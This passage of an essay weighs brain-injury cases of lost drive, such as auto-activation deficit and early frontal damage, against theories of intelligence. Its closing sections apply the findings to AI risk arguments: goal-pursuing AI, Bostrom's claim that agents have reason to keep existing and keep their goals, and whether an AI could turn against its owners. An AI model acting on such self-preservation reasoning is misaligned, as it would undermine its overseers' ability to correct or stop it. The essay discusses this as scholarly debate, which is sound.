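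Their comparison with 25 lesions that caused weakness on one side of the body is more convincing, because it is the kind of check that Siddiqi and Fox recommend. However, strokes that cause weakness damage movement pathways, so the two groups differed in where the damage was as well as in its effect on motivation. A stricter comparison would use people who kept their drive despite damage to the same structures, such as the caudate or globus pallidus. Such people seem to be common, since Bhatia and Marsden found abulia after only 10% of injuries to the putamen and globus pallidus. If their lesions were just as strongly connected to the cingulate, the connection could not explain why the other patients had stopped acting.

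## Whether drive and general intelligence come as one package

LD's matrix scores show that an adult can lose most of their drive and still solve new problems about as well as other people. It would be easy to conclude that intelligence doesn't depend on drive, but that runs together three separate claims:

- Drive and intelligence can come apart in an adult.
- Intelligence can develop in a person who never had much drive.
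- A person without drive can still do what intelligence is for.

Adult brain injuries are direct evidence only about whether an adult can lose drive and keep general intelligence. LD had ordinary wants for 26 years before his overdose, and Habib's professor had spent decades starting work at three in the morning. As children, both had presumably asked questions, practiced things and tried again when they failed. Their test scores show how much ability remained after they lost their drive, but not whether anyone could have acquired that ability without it. Answering that would require studying someone who lost their drive before they had learned much.

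### Frontal damage in infancy and childhood

The closest evidence comes from people whose frontal lobes were damaged very early in life. The best known is J.P., who was born in Louisville, Kentucky, in 1912 after a difficult delivery. When he was 20, a surgeon opened his skull and found that the right prefrontal lobe was missing and the left had degenerated. Benjamin, Schildkrout and colleagues tracked down a film of pathologists examining J.P.'s brain after his death, and concluded that massive bleeding around the time of birth had caused the damage (*Life-long deficits in social adaptation and the frontal lobes*, 2022).

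J.P. walked and talked by the age of one. Psychologists tested his IQ repeatedly until he was in his late forties and put it between 90 and 105. He read and spelled well and remembered books in detail. But according to one evaluation at 13, he was worse at planning ahead and learning from experience than an average seven-year-old. As a teenager he began stealing cars, usually ones with the key in the ignition. He would drive in whatever direction the car was facing until it ran out of fuel, then call his parents to fetch him.

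*The Comportmental Learning Disabilities of Early Frontal Lobe Damage* (Price, Daffner and colleagues, 1990) describes two more people. G.K. had bleeding around the brain in his first week of life, and a car hit M.H. when she was four. Both became impulsive, had no lasting friendships, and did not learn from punishment.

In the largest series, *Consistency of neuropsychological outcome following damage to prefrontal cortex* (2009), Anderson, Wisnowski and colleagues in Iowa studied seven people who had prefrontal damage before birth or by age five. Six had severe social problems, and five of those six had generally normal intellectual ability. None of the three adults could live independently. Seven other people with childhood damage outside the frontal lobes had no severe social problems, and the two adults among them had college degrees and jobs.

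The same laboratory appears to have described two of the seven frontal patients, a woman and a man, in more detail in 1999. The table also includes GC, a girl in Argentina whose frontal lobes are almost entirely absent.

| Patient | Age at damage | IQ | Schooling | Later life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J.P. | Around birth | 90–105 | Left before finishing tenth grade | Many short-lived jobs, 12 arrests by age 31 |
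| G.K. | First week | 96 | Finished high school | 27 psychiatric admissions and 8 prison terms in ten years |
| M.H. | 4 years | 78 | Finished high school at 20, with extra tutoring | Temporary jobs, baby in foster care |
| Iowa woman | 15 months | 99 | Seemed capable to her teachers but didn't finish her work | Could not keep a job, depended on her parents |
| Iowa man | 3 months | 98 | Finished high school | Could not keep a job, large debts |
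| GC | Probably before birth | Low at age 3, no figure | Lasted three months in primary school | Aged 8 when last tested |

Most of these people had plenty of impulses. J.P. was wandering a mile from home before he was three, and as an adult he hitchhiked hundreds of miles at a time. Anderson and colleagues rated six of their seven patients as severely impulsive. These cases therefore show disordered conduct much more than a lack of drive.

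The Iowa man comes closest to someone who grew up without much drive. By age nine he had a general lack of motivation. He got through high school, but once school no longer structured his days, he did little except watch television and listen to music, and his living quarters were filthy. Yet he scored at the 75th percentile on a test of copying patterns with blocks. He was not inert in every way, though, because he also stole, threatened people and spent recklessly.

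People do not seem to need long-term goals of their own to develop an average IQ. Several of these people never formed a realistic plan for their future, but they learned to read, calculate and answer an examiner's questions about as well as their peers. They had a lot of help, though. J.P. did his best schoolwork at a small private school with individual tutors. Price and colleagues note that both of their patients responded to firm guidance at home and at school but never learned to govern themselves. Parents and teachers may have spent years giving them the kind of direction an examiner gives during a test.

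Their average IQs also made their reasoning look better than it was. Price and colleagues showed G.K. and M.H. a picture of four plants, two healthy and two dying, that had received different combinations of plant food, water and leaf lotion. Neither patient could work out that only the food mattered. In an earlier study of middle-class students, 85% of sixth graders showed at least some sign of the kind of reasoning this problem requires. G.K. failed the plant problem as an adult with an IQ of 96. The two Iowa patients did badly on a puzzle that involves moving disks between pegs in the right order.

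They also reasoned about moral dilemmas like ten-year-olds, mostly in terms of avoiding punishment, whereas EVR, who was injured at 35, could still explain social rules well. The Iowa researchers suggested that early damage had disrupted how the brain handles reward and punishment, so the patients never acquired knowledge that depends on that process. If so, only some mental abilities can develop without normal motivation. Vocabulary and arithmetic may survive because adults teach them directly, while much of social judgment comes from caring how other people react.

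GC has roughly the opposite problem to a person with auto-activation deficit. Ibáñez, Zimerman and colleagues (2018), in *Early bilateral and massive compromise of the frontal lobes*, found that she had severe trouble with abstract thinking and self-control but no sign of abulia. She started games of make-believe without prompting, and she was irritable, impulsive and aggressive toward other children. Her case suggests that a child can develop plenty of drive with hardly any frontal cortex. How limited her intelligence is remains less clear, because she refused many of the tests.

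### The missing case of a child without drive

The most direct test would be a child who had auto-activation deficit from infancy, but nobody seems to have described one. The young woman who lay in the sun in Corsica was already 19. A few children have had early damage to the globus pallidus on both sides, the site most often affected in Laplane's patients, but doctors reported them for other reasons.

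Saeedi, Esfandiary and Almasi Dooghaee (2016), in *Childhood Neurogenic Stuttering Due to Bilateral Congenital Abnormality in Globus Pallidus*, describe a seven-year-old boy whose most obvious problem was a stutter. *Stable clinical course in three siblings with late-onset isolated sulfite oxidase deficiency* includes a girl who fell ill at 14 months. At five and a half she had a normal vocabulary, but she could walk only a few unsteady steps and a developmental test showed a mild language delay. Her vocabulary suggests that a child can learn many words despite pallidal damage, but it is relevant to drive only if she lacked drive.

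The absence of cases has at least two explanations with opposite implications, so it leaves open whether intelligence can develop without drive. Parents prompt small children all day, so a child with little drive might learn fairly normally and simply seem placid. Alternatively, a baby who never reached for things, babbled or explored might hardly learn at all, and doctors would then diagnose a severe intellectual disability rather than a lack of drive.

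### Motivation as a separate function

Habib argues in *Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease* that motivation is a distinct function that turns emotion into action. He complains that most standard neuropsychology textbooks did not list the word in their indexes. In his view, neurologists had treated motivation either as a general level of brain activation or as part of cognition, when it belongs with emotion.

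The main alternative is that intelligence is the organization of behavior by goals. Duncan's account of fluid intelligence is close to this view because it treats reasoning as assembling a mental program for a task. *My Naturalistic Awakening* goes further and describes intelligence as an engine that steers the future rather than a property that a mind has. One argument for this view is that thinking involves constant choices. Someone working on a hard problem has to decide which idea to try next, how long to stay with it and which missing fact to look up. A person with no goals would have no basis for these choices.

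The two views lead to different expectations about people who lose their drive.

| | Motivation is a separate function | Intelligence is behavior organized by goals |
|---|---|---|
| Short problems set by an examiner | Normal | Often normal, because the examiner supplies the goal |
| Long, open-ended problems | Normal with enough encouragement | Poor, even with encouragement |
| When drive returns | Reasoning stays the same | Reasoning improves |

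LD's average matrix scores fit both views, but his recovery fits Habib's better, because his matrix score did not rise as his drive returned.

The professor's failure at card sorting gives some support to the rival view, but Riveros and colleagues note that some people lose their self-activation without any cognitive impairment. The evidence favors Habib's view for short problems. The two views differ most on long problems, which the usual tests hardly cover.

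Researchers could give inert patients an hour-long problem that they had to break down for themselves, such as planning a journey with many connections. The examiner would say only "carry on" whenever they stopped. If motivation is separate from intelligence, this encouragement should be enough for them to solve the problem. If thinking itself needs goals, patients would keep working but without direction, and would improve only if the examiner suggested what to do next.

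Philosophers have a related dispute about whether judging an action to be right is enough to make a person want to do it. People with ventromedial damage seem to show that it isn't, because they can say what they ought to do but often don't do it. Michael Cholbi replied that these patients do not have moral beliefs. Roskies (2006), in *Patients With Ventromedial Frontal Damage Have Moral Beliefs*, argued that explaining their behavior requires crediting them with such beliefs, even on Cholbi's assumptions. Habib's professor makes the question harder to settle, because a sense of duty still seemed to motivate him after he had lost most of his desires.

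### What intelligence is for

Whether a person without drive can put their intelligence to use depends on whether someone else prompts them. Suppose an engineer with auto-activation deficit is in a chemical plant's control room while the pressure in a tank slowly rises. He says nothing unless a colleague asks about the gauge, and then he correctly explains that the tank will burst within the hour and which valve to open.

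The engineer would still be very useful alongside an attentive colleague. But the colleague has to know that the gauge is worth asking about, and noticing that is a large part of the engineer's job. The professor could still do some routine teaching, but he would have been much less able to choose a new research question and pursue it for years. People without drive can therefore answer other people's questions, but, like the young woman on the beach, they cannot rely on their intelligence to look after themselves.

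### The premise about goal-directed AI

Some arguments that advanced AI will be dangerous assume that highly capable systems will tend to pursue goals persistently. In a strong version of this view, *Foom & Doom 2* argues that, unless there is a conceptual breakthrough, future AI will be unlike present language models and will pursue its goals ruthlessly, with no concern for whether people live or die.

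This premise is easy to confuse with the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom (2012) defines in *The Superintelligent Will* as the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A brilliant machine might therefore want only to count the grains of sand on an island. *Orthogonality* treats how smart an agent is and what it ultimately wants as independent questions.

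Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is about which goals an intelligent agent could have, not whether it must have any. Cases of auto-activation deficit are therefore not evidence for or against it. They are relevant to his further argument that agents with almost any long-term goal have reason to stay in existence and keep that goal, since both would help them achieve it. A system with no lasting goals would not have this reason. *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* uses "orthogonal" in a different sense, to mean that a system can reason and plan very well without goals of its own.

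In March 2005, two people on an internet mailing list used evidence from brain injury to argue about whether drive and general intelligence come as one package. Rafal Smigrodzki had read about athymhormia, another name for auto-activation deficit. He pointed out that the human brain has complex circuits devoted to producing motivation, and that people who lose them can still think when someone prompts them. He argued that an AI built like a cortex without those circuits would therefore be unlikely to turn against its owners. He expected the first useful general AI to be at least mildly athymhormic.

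Yudkowsky (2005), in *The athymhormic AI*, replied that a thinking system needs goals to decide what to think about and how to use its computing power. In his view, evolution gave humans a patchwork of separate mechanisms, so an injury can disable the one for eating and spare the one for thinking. He argued that a well-designed AI would use the same mechanism for both, and that any design that could lose its drive would fall behind its competitors. He also wondered whether these patients were relying on old habits, and suggested that if he lost his own drive, he might keep the reasoning skills that had become automatic but stop improving them.

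LD's matrix scores are some evidence that more than old habits survive, since the problems were new to him. But his general skill at such problems could have come from years of earlier learning. The cases also don't weaken Yudkowsky's argument about competition, because they show only that a mind can reason without much drive, not that it would do as well as a mind with both.

Other writers treat motivation as a separate part of an AI but expect engineers to build it anyway. In *On the dangers of AI (Phase 2)*, the cognitive scientist Loosemore (2005) argued that an AI would need a motivational system underneath its intelligence, with curiosity as the default. Without curiosity, he wrote, "it just lies in the crib and dribbles." This guess about development remains untested because the childhood cases are missing. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has proposed a brain-inspired design with a separate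 component called the Intrinsic Cost module. *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* argues that making such a system safe depends largely on that module. If engineers add a drive on purpose, it matters little that intelligence can exist without one.

The main weakness in arguing from patients to machines is that a lesion removes a motivational apparatus that evolution built, and training may not build one in a machine. Habib thinks all animals need some such apparatus to survive, so everyone with auto-activation deficit presumably had a working one before the injury. AI systems have no such history, and *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything* argues that training selects them for how well they perform tasks, not for surviving on their own, so they need not develop drives like an animal's.

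However, some tasks reward persistence. If developers train a system on jobs that take days, training will favor versions that keep going, work around obstacles and return to the job after an interruption. Such a system might never choose a goal for itself, but it would still be very different from the patients in Paris and Marseille, who usually stopped soon after people stopped prompting them.
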